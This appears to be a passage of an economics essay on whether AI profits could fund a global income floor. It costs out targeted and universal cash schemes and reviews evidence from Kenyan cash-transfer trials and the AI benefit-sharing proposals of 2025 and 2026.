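A windfall contract could guarantee everyone a minimum, though O'Keefe and colleagues don't propose this. The contract would have to set the level, such as the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day, and specify who measures whether people have reached it. The distributor would then have to help the people furthest below that level first, and could pay for other projects only after everyone had reached it.

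The distributor would also need savings, because profits can fall suddenly. About $31 billion of Nvidia's profits in the year to July came from gains on shares in other companies, which can turn into losses the next year. People who rely on a floor need the money most in a bad year, when the firm may owe nothing.

Savings might still not be enough. To guarantee the floor by itself, a firm would have to pay either what the windfall function requires or the yearly cost of bringing everyone up to the floor, whichever is larger. At present the cost of the floor is probably far larger, so the promise would cost the firm a great deal from the first day, and its directors could no longer defend it as a small expected cost.

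The contract could limit the payment to a fraction k of the firm's profits P. The firm would then owe

min(kP, max(D, F)),

but the floor would fail whenever kP was less than F. A firm can limit what it pays or guarantee what people receive, and it can do both only if somebody else, such as a group of governments, agrees to cover the difference. Those governments would also have to keep up their existing support for the poor. If they cut it as the distributor's payments arrived, the money would relieve their budgets and the poorest people would be no better off.

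## What would a global income floor cost, and what would it do?

Cash payments could lift nearly everyone above the World Bank's older poverty line of $2.15 a day for about $300 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of world output. For today's $3 line, the cost would probably be closer to $500 billion. Both sums are several times what would be needed if the people making the payments knew exactly how poor each family was.

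### The poverty gap

The poverty gap is the sum needed to bring every poor person up to the poverty line. If three people live on $1.00, $1.65 and $5.00 a day and the line is $2.15, the gap is 1.15 + 0.50 = $1.65 a day. The gap for the whole world in 2023 was about $86 billion, or 0.08 per cent of world output.

No government could end poverty for that sum, because none knows what each family needs. Household surveys typically cover between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Asking every family what it consumes would be far too expensive, and families would have a reason to understate their consumption if money depended on their answers. Most programmes therefore rely on proxies officials can check, such as what a house is made of.

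Suppose two people live in identical houses, one on $1.15 a day and the other on $3.15. An official who sees only the houses has to pay both of them $1 a day to be sure of bringing the poorer one up to the $2.15 line, so closing a $1 gap costs $2.

### Pricing a realistic programme

In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this lack of information adds to the cost. Using surveys from 23 countries, they put the cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1 per cent of humanity at about 0.3 per cent of world output. Their September 2026 revision used 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, and the cost as a share of world output hardly changed.

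For each country, they used 60 per cent of the surveyed households to work out a payment rule and the other 40 per cent to test it. The rule could use 40 to 420 characteristics, such as family size, schooling and appliances. They left out income, which is hard to verify, and ethnicity and religion, which would be controversial.

The rule closes as much of the poverty gap as the budget allows. An extra dollar for a group of similar-looking people closes the gap only for those who are still below the line. It therefore does most good in the group with the largest share of people still below it, and the best rule evens out that share across all the groups that get money. Let c be the poverty line, and let q(x) be the level of consumption that a fixed fraction α of people with characteristics x fall below. Each person with those characteristics then gets

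t(x) = max(0, c − q(x)).

Suppose α, the share of each group that stays poor, is 2 per cent. If 2 per cent of people in brick houses live on less than $1.80 a day, everyone in a brick house gets 35 cents a day. If 2 per cent of people in mud houses live on less than 90 cents a day, everyone in a mud house gets $1.25 a day. A bigger budget allows a smaller α.

Sahoo and colleagues prove that this rule also minimizes the highest poverty rate in any group for a given budget, which is a kind of maximin between groups. Within each group, though, the people left below the line are the poorest. For example, someone in a brick house who lives on 60 cents a day gets the same 35 cents as a comfortable neighbour.

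The table shows the annual cost of different schemes in the 34 countries, in 2023 dollars. All but the last would reduce extreme poverty from an average of 13 per cent to 1 per cent of each country's population. The last four figures follow from percentages in the revised study.

| Scheme | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Exact top-ups, if everyone's consumption were known | $52 billion |
| Payments that vary with a household's characteristics | $211 billion |
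| One size of payment, for eligible households only | $293 billion |
| Payments that vary only by place | $306 billion |
| The same payment for everyone in a country | $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day for everyone | $1.1 trillion |

Only the last scheme is literally a floor. If 1 per cent of humanity stayed in extreme poverty, that would be about 80 million people, some of whom would get nothing because they looked too well off. The remaining poor households cost more and more to find, until paying everyone is the cheapest way to reach them all. Someone who judges by the condition of the worst-off therefore has a good reason to prefer the universal payment, although it costs five times as much as the best targeted scheme. Governments could recover part of the difference by taxing people who didn't need the money. But the extra $900 billion could instead pay for many clinics, which might do more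 for the same people.

Better information costs little compared with the payments it saves. In Togo, giving every household a questionnaire would cost $16 million more than using satellite images alone, but it would save $272 million in payments.

Sahoo and colleagues estimated the worldwide cost from a pattern in their results. Poor people are harder to find where there are few of them, so the cost is a larger multiple of the poverty gap. Applying this pattern to the remaining countries gives a worldwide total of $304 billion a year, the 0.28 per cent of world output mentioned above. Raising the line to $3 increases the cost in the 34 countries by 64 per cent. If the same were true everywhere, the worldwide cost would be about $500 billion a year, or 0.46 per cent of output.

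These figures leave out the cost of running the scheme, which is probably small. Registering a household usually costs $1 to $3, and payment companies charge at most about 3 per cent. The surveys also miss many refugees and displaced people. Paying $2.15 a day to all of them would add at most 0.04 per cent of world output.

### Who could pay?

The poorest countries couldn't pay for this themselves. In the 34 countries, the best targeted scheme would cost 16 per cent of national output on average. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024) describes a calculation by Hoy and Sumner in which each country taxes its own residents' income above $10 a day at 50 per cent. That tax would end only 52 per cent of the world's extreme poverty. Adding the money governments spend on armies and fossil-fuel subsidies would raise the share to 77 per cent.

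Foreign aid would not cover the floor, and it is shrinking. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that aid from its main group of donors fell by 23.1 per cent to $174.3 billion in 2025, the largest drop on record. It expects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026. The floor would cost about 1.7 times the 2025 total, and donors couldn't simply redirect existing aid to it, because people would lose what that aid now provides.

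Voters in rich countries may be more generous than their governments. Sahoo and colleagues report an early 2026 survey of 18 countries in which 73.5 per cent of respondents in the richer countries supported giving 0.5 per cent of national output to the governments of poor countries. Almost 60 per cent said they would give 0.5 per cent of their own income if everyone doing so would end extreme poverty. These answers did not commit respondents to paying, so they may overstate willingness to give.

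### Could AI money cover it?

In the example from *The Windfall Clause*, a hugely profitable firm owes $488.12 billion in 2060. That sum is in 2010 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2023. In 2023 dollars, the firm would owe

488.12 × 1.40 = 683 billion dollars,

which is more than twice the $304 billion. But the example gives a firm only a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits, and calls even that optimistic. The expected payment is therefore $6.8 billion a year, and it would start when a farmer who is 40 today is 74.

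Current revenue is a better guide to what AI companies could pay now. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, at the rate it had reached by the end of November. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If both companies gave away a tenth of their revenue at these rates, they would pay

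0.10 × (50 + 4 × 17) = 11.8 billion dollars a year.

The table compares these sums with the cost of the floor. The first row is what Nvidia and Alphabet would owe today under the illustrative windfall function.

| Source of money | Yearly sum | Share of cost, $2.15 line | Share of cost, $3 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause today, two firms | $1.2 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| A tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $11.8 billion | 4% | 2% |
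| All of their revenue | $118 billion | 39% | 24% |
| Windfall example for 2060 | $683 billion | 225% | 137% |

Prices have risen since 2023, so the shares in the first three rows are slightly too high. The companies' combined revenue would have to grow about 26-fold before a tenth of it could pay for a floor at even the lower line. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, and OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, so investors would in effect pay for the floor.

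The floor is therefore far too expensive for today's AI developers, but the world economy could afford it. If AI added half a per cent to world output and governments taxed all of that gain, they could pay for the $3 line. A floor is more likely to come soon from governments than from a clause that depends on one firm's enormous success.

### What regular payments did in Kenya

A trial in rural Kenya, with payments from the charity GiveDirectly, comes closest to testing a lasting floor. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes how researchers randomly assigned 295 villages, with 14,474 households, to four groups. In 44 villages, each adult was to get about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs. Adults in 80 villages got regular payments for only two years, those in 71 got a lump sum, and those in the other 100 got nothing.

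Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared the groups when the long-term and short-term payments had delivered the same amount. Villages with the 12-year promise had more businesses and higher business earnings, mostly outside farming. People didn't work less overall, though some moved from wage jobs to working for themselves. Lump sums did at least as well, but the two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects.

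A likely reason is that starting a business takes a large sum at once. A lump sum provides it directly, and people who expect 12 years of payments can more safely save the early ones. So part of an income floor's value depends on whether people believe it will last.

The same team surveyed households during the pandemic for *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (2020) and found that recipients had lost the early income gains from their new businesses. They were still less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed than people in the comparison villages, but the differences were modest. This is weak evidence that cash makes people permanently richer, but it is more encouraging evidence for an income floor, since the payments kept coming when the businesses failed.

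### Neighbours, prices and infant deaths

If a village gets a lot of money at once, shopkeepers might raise their prices, which would leave neighbours who received no money worse off. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues tested this in 653 Kenyan villages in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in villages chosen at random. The money amounted to over 15 per cent of the local economy.

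Prices hardly rose. Recipients consumed and owned more. Households and firms that got no money also gained, because recipients spent much of theirs nearby. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar increased local economic activity by $2.50. But we can't divide the cost of a floor by 2.5, because the further gains don't all go to the poorest. Sahoo and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same payments, which found somewhat larger effects for households that would otherwise have been less poor.

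The payments also seem to have saved many children's lives. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) found that the cash reduced deaths before age one by 48 per cent and deaths before age five by 45 per cent. They collected records of more than 100,000 births because child deaths are rare enough, even in rural Kenya, that measuring any change requires a very large sample, as co-author Edward Miguel explained to Michigan Public in *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies' lives* (2025).

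Women who got the money did 53 per cent less work around the time of birth, and hospital births rose by 45 per cent. Births also rose by 10 per cent for a while. Walker and colleagues rule out the possibility that healthier families choosing to have children distorted the comparison, because deaths fell most where the money came after a pregnancy had begun.

The effect faded quickly when the money came more than three months before or after a birth. A single payment therefore protects only children born around that time, while permanent monthly payments would cover every pregnancy. They might protect each child less, though, because each payment would be much smaller than $1,000 and may not cover a hospital bill.

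Deaths fell mainly in households whose consumption rose little, perhaps because they spent the money on health or used it to rest. A survey of living standards would therefore have shown little improvement in the households where the cash prevented the most deaths.

### What cash can't buy

A woman can pay for a hospital birth only if a hospital is within reach. Many of the rural Rwandan communities in the electricity study had no school or health centre. Steady demand might eventually attract a private nurse or teacher, but a poor hamlet is an unpromising market, and no single family will pay for a road or a vaccination campaign that benefits everyone.

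Where there is no security, armed men can take the money. If fighting has cut off the roads, extra cash mostly raises the price of the remaining food. The Kenyan villages were peaceful and had working markets, so the trials provide little evidence about such places. Sahoo and colleagues left Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan out of their sample for lack of reliable exchange rates. Many of the worst-off people probably live in countries like these, where a cash-only floor would be hardest to maintain.

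### From villages to the whole world

The floor would be about as large relative to the economies of the 34 countries as the $1,000 payments were relative to the economies of the Kenyan villages. But villagers with more to spend can buy extra goods from the next town, which helps to keep prices down, whereas a whole country has to produce the extra goods or import them.

Paying for the floor from abroad would also require exchanging huge sums of foreign money for local currency. One estimate cited by Sahoo and colleagues implies that an inflow worth 1 per cent of national output raises a currency's real value by about 1.5 per cent, and another implies a much larger rise. Each donated dollar would then buy less, and farmers who export coffee or cotton would earn less for their crops. Spending on imports would offset some of this. The countries now get aid worth 7 per cent of their output on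 average, so a floor costing another 16 per cent would bring in far more than they are used to.

Keeping the floor in place would require new surveys, because families often move in and out of poverty and an eligibility rule based on old survey data soon pays the wrong people. People might also work less or hide their belongings to qualify. So far, though, reviews of cash programmes have found that recipients tend to earn more from other sources, and a study in Indonesia found little sign that families changed what they bought to stay eligible. But families would have more reason to change their behaviour if the rule applied for life.

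Donors would also have to keep paying, and aid budgets can fall by almost a quarter in a year. An endowment would protect the floor from such cuts, but it would need about $6.1 trillion to produce $304 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. That $6.1 trillion is more than fifty times the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

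## Do the benefit-sharing plans of 2025 and 2026 guarantee anyone a minimum?

None of the main plans guarantees anyone a minimum income. Most would pay out part of a company's value or revenue, so the payments could shrink when people most needed them. The plans that would pay individuals directly cover only Americans, and those that could help poor people abroad don't promise anything to any particular person.

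Benefit sharing means efforts to spread AI's gains to people and countries that would otherwise get little of them. Anthropic plans to put some of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation already owns a large stake in OpenAI. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to take half of the leading AI companies. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a tax on AI use. The United Nations has proposed a fund to help developing countries build up their own use of AI.

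| Plan | Who is eligible? | Guaranteed minimum? | Who can withdraw it? | Does it reach other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Undecided | No | Anthropic | Possibly |
| OpenAI Foundation | Organisations it chooses | No | Its directors | Possibly |
| Sanders bill | Americans | No | Congress | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Every citizen | No | Congress | No |
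| Tax on AI use | Whoever the government chooses | No | Congress | Only if the government chooses |
| UN fund for AI | Developing countries | No | Donors | Yes |

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced its fund in October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent that the company's value rises above a set baseline.

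Suppose the baseline is 100 and each step is a rise of 50 per cent from the last one.

| Company's value | Fund's share | Fund's value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 150 | 7% | 10.5 |
| 225 | 9% | 20.25 |

The fund would get 11 per cent of the first increase in the company's value and 13 per cent of the second. This resembles a windfall clause, whose rates also rise with a firm's success. But a windfall clause binds the firm, while Anthropic's board could decline to add any shares. If it did, the fund would be worth 11.25 at the last step, a little over half its value with the added shares.

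The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. At that price, 5 per cent of the shares would be worth about $88 billion. If the fund spent a twentieth of this each year, it would pay out $4.4 billion, or about $5.30 for each person in extreme poverty. The next day the shares fell by about 8 per cent, closing at $88.91 according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). A fall of that size would cost the fund about $7 billion, more than it would pay out in a year and a half.

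EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported on 26 October that stockholders still had to approve the plan, and that the fund's recipients and governance were undecided. It is unclear whether stockholders have approved it since. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. If the plan were put to a vote as a general matter after the public offering, the founders could approve or reject it without anyone else's support.

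The board would decide on any later additions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and existing trustees choose new trustees. This gives some protection against directors who care only about profit, but the people who might depend on the money have no vote.

The fund would also be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. But the owner of a limited liability company can usually rewrite its rules, whereas a charity must keep using its assets for charitable purposes even if its founders change their minds. Unlike the distributor of a windfall clause, a fund that Anthropic owns could hardly sue Anthropic.

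The recipients could include the world's poorest people, since Anthropic mentions "direct distributions to specific populations" as one possibility. But its main example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it has already committed $200 million to that problem. Few of these workers are likely to be among the world's worst-off.

The fund is only part of what Anthropic and its staff have pledged. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate. Together with the fund, these pledges come to roughly 20 per cent of the company's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Those shares are worth $350 billion at the first-day price, and spending a twentieth of that each year would cover about 6 per cent of the cost of the worldwide scheme at the $2.15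 line. The founders and employees could give to any cause, so no one can say how much would go to poor people.

### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI became a for-profit company in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept control of it and received a stake. At the end of that year, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings make it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

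In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or $1 for every $4,000 it owned. Its giving has since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing, reports that it approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million. Giving away 5 per cent of its assets each year would amount to about $8.4 billion annually.

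One difficulty is that OpenAI is a private company, and the foundation can't spend its shares on aid until it sells them or OpenAI pays dividends. Each share it sells reduces its claim on later profits. If OpenAI becomes far more valuable, waiting would let the foundation help more people eventually, but it wouldn't help a child who is hungry now. If OpenAI fails, the shares the foundation kept would help no one. The foundation's stated purpose, to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity, doesn't determine how long it should wait.

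### Public ownership and AI dividends

Sanders's bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would pay it in shares, which a public fund would own. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI, so that the tax would apply only to the AI part.

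A board of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. It could use the fund's votes to oppose company decisions that threatened widespread job losses. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the shares' average market value on dividends for the public and on needs such as health care and housing. Sanders estimates that the first dividends would be about $1,000 per person.

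Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. At a 5 per cent payout, the fund would need $6.8 trillion in shares, even if it spent nothing on housing or health care. It couldn't sell any of them, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Since dividends normally go to all shareholders alike, Anthropic would have to pay out 5 per cent of its whole value, or about $88 billion at the first-day price, which is more than it now takes in each year. Many AI companies aren't profitable yet, as Sanders acknowledges, so the early dividends would probably be much smaller than $1,000.

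Even $1,000 a year is $2.74 a day, which nobody in the United States could live on. In the poorest countries, it would lift almost anyone above the World Bank's older poverty line. The $340 billion is slightly more than the estimated cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1 per cent of humanity at that line. A bill that helped every American a little could therefore cost as much as one that greatly improved the lives of the world's poorest people, but American voters have obvious reasons to prefer the first.

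The bill might also miss some of the poorest Americans. If officials relied on tax records to pay the dividends, people who earn too little to file a return could go without.

The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, but the idea of a public stake has support in both parties. President Trump has talked about giving the public "pieces" of the AI companies. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. Amodei has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains could pay for it, and he also mentions giving everyone an investment account. None of these proposals guarantees a fixed minimum.

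A public fund can last a long time without guaranteeing how much it pays people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, though the fund still had tens of billions of dollars, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Residents had no right to any particular amount, and Americans would seem to be in the same position under Sanders's bill.

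### A tax on tokens

In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax", named after the short pieces of text that language models read and write. It would give the government perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue to redistribute. At current revenue rates, the tax would raise about $3.5 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic together, or roughly $10 for each American.

A government could instead charge a fixed amount per token. Suppose the charge starts at 3 per cent of the price, then the price falls by 90 per cent and people use five times as many tokens. The charge would raise five times as much as before, whereas a 3 per cent tax on the companies' revenue would raise half as much. But the charge would now be 30 per cent of the price, giving users a strong reason to run free models on their own computers, where it would be hard to collect.

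### Resources, access or money

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describe three ways to share AI's benefits internationally. Countries can share the resources needed to build AI (such as computing power, data and training), access to finished systems, or the profits.

Only sharing money can guarantee people a minimum income. A data centre helps a country's engineers long before it helps a farm labourer, if it ever does, and free access to a model is of little use to someone without a phone. Sharing money is also less risky for the countries that lead in AI, since nobody can use a cash payment to train a dangerous system. But it most obviously costs the giver something, whereas sharing access can bring a company new customers and sharing chips can bring a government new allies.

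The UN's proposed fund mainly takes the first route. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. That is about 1 per cent of the yearly cost of the worldwide income scheme. The fund might still be worthwhile, since a health ministry with its own experts can test an AI tool before using it on patients. But contributions would be voluntary, and the help would go to countries, some of whose governments neglect their poorest citizens.

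The plans that could reach the world's poorest people are therefore the ones that depend most on continued goodwill. Americans could at least vote against politicians who cut their dividend, but a farmer in Malawi has no vote over Anthropic's board or the donors to a UN fund.

### Who would control the capital?

The right to vote may be worth less once most people's labour earns little. Full automation would end the threat of a strike and the government's need for workers' taxes, so the owners and the government might stop supporting everyone else.

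In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare schemes by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that would produce most income after AGI. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Scheme | What people get | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
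| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the government owns | Their government also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own | They can shut it down |

Shareholders keep their claim on a company's profits wherever it moves, while a government may lose the power to tax a company that leaves, so a sovereign wealth fund or individually owned shares are safer in this respect than a basic income. Trammell and Ho add that control has more than one dimension, since a government that owned half of a company and answered to its voters might influence it more than millions of small shareholders who never attended a meeting.

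Owning shares also doesn't necessarily bring control. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, but Zinner explains that these shares carry no vote on general matters. The founders' special share carries a majority of those votes but no claim on profits. If the public received shares like Amazon's, people would be entitled to their part of any dividend but would have no say in whether the company paid one.

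The kill switch, which would let each citizen quickly turn off some valuable equipment they own, is the closest substitute for a strike. Trammell and Ho include it mainly to show how far the principle could go, and they acknowledge that building such switches into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. A poor owner would also be an easy target for anyone who wanted to buy or steal the switch.

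Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might provide capital itself instead of giving people cash and letting them buy shares if they want security. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Concentrated ownership may harm everyone by giving a few people too much power, so each person who owns capital also protects others. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

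These reasons are stronger for people with something to spare than for the very poor, who benefit from control over capital only if they can survive until it pays. To make shares a lasting source of income, the government might forbid people to sell them. A $1,000 holding that paid 5 per cent would then give a family $50 a year. In the Kenyan trial, $1,000 in cash around the time of a birth greatly reduced infant deaths, and $50 would probably not have done so.

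### What could a government still tax?

Governments now get most of their revenue by taxing wages and purchases. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what would happen to this revenue in two stages.

In the first stage, AI replaces much human labour, so taxes on wages raise less. Taxes on consumption still raise money, because the owners of capital spend some of their income. Suppose an investor earns $1 million a year, spends $200,000 and reinvests the rest. A 20 per cent tax on spending raises $40,000 and leaves the other $800,000 free to finance growth.

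In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it to expand. Human consumption becomes a small part of the economy, so taxing it no longer raises enough revenue. The government then has to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where cutting more wood now leaves fewer trees to grow. The best tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

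Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A yearly tax of 15 per cent of its value leaves it growing by 5 per cent, while a tax of 5 per cent leaves it growing by 15 per cent. The higher tax raises three times as much in the first year, but after about 12 years the lower tax raises more each year. The lower tax is better for people who will be alive and secure in 2060. But if those people will be rich anyway, someone who judges by the condition of the worst-off should prefer the higher tax at first, because it helps people who are poor now.

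Neither tax raises much money where the poorest people live. A country whose people spend $3 a day would collect 60 cents per person a day from a 20 per cent tax on consumption, all of it from people who badly need the money. Most of the AI systems, and the investors who own them, would be in other countries. Korinek and Lockwood's taxes could pay for a generous floor in the United States while leaving Malawi dependent on American decisions.

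### Spreading ownership early

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, argues for spreading ownership of AI before it produces enormous fortunes. This approach, called predistribution, changes who earns income, so governments have less to redistribute afterwards. Its main advantage is political, because a few people who own nearly everything can resist a new tax more easily than they can take back shares that millions already own.

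Buying AI shares early could also be cheaper. Someone who wanted a dollar a day from investments that pay 5 per cent a year would need about $7,300. If AI shares returned 15 per cent a year for 15 years, $900 invested today would grow to that amount. Buying a $900 stake for everyone in extreme poverty would cost about $740 billion now, compared with $6 trillion if we waited 15 years and gave each person the full $7,300.

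But share prices already reflect investors' expectations that AI companies will grow. A return of 15 per cent a year for 15 years is possible, but nobody can promise it, and people who live on $2 a day are badly placed to bear the loss if it doesn't come. Early ownership can make a later floor more secure, but poor people would get nothing while the investment grew, so they would need other support during those 15 years.

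Anthropic's fund would set shares aside early, which is part of what predistribution requires. But the company would keep the shares, so the fund would not spread ownership to anyone.

### Support for people who don't work

Trammell and Ho suggest that fears about a future without labour may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, including disabled people, the destitute and especially the elderly. No law of nature prevents this support from continuing indefinitely.

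They explain how such support could last even if every rich person would rather not pay. When one rich person cheats on taxes, the others in effect pay for the courts that punish the cheat. They keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped. This can work even if the recipients have no power, provided the people who pay continue to expect each other to pay.

This is a good reply to the claim that transfers must end when labour loses its value, but it doesn't show that transfers would survive. Today's recipients live among workers who can vote and strike, and who support pensions partly because they hope to draw one. Full automation would remove much of the power behind that support, even if the habit of paying remained.

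Oil-producing countries are probably the closest comparison, since their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Norway has used its oil fund to pay for public services, while Equatorial Guinea has left many of its citizens poor despite large oil revenues. Norway was already a democracy with a strong welfare state when it found oil. This suggests that a country is more likely to share AI's gains if its institutions are sound before the money arrives, though two examples aren't enough to prove it.

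The evidence from rich countries also mostly concerns support for people within their own borders. Their governments typically spend about a fifth of national output on pensions, health care and other social support, but well under half a per cent on foreign aid. Kuwait gives its citizens generous benefits from its oil money but largely excludes foreign workers and their families, even though they make up most of its residents.

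So the reply gives an unemployed American more reason for hope than a Malawian farmer, who is outside the arrangement that keeps rich taxpayers paying. Owning shares could give the farmer a firmer claim, because a company pays the same dividend on a share whether its owner lives in Malawi or California, but none of these plans promises anyone in Malawi a share.
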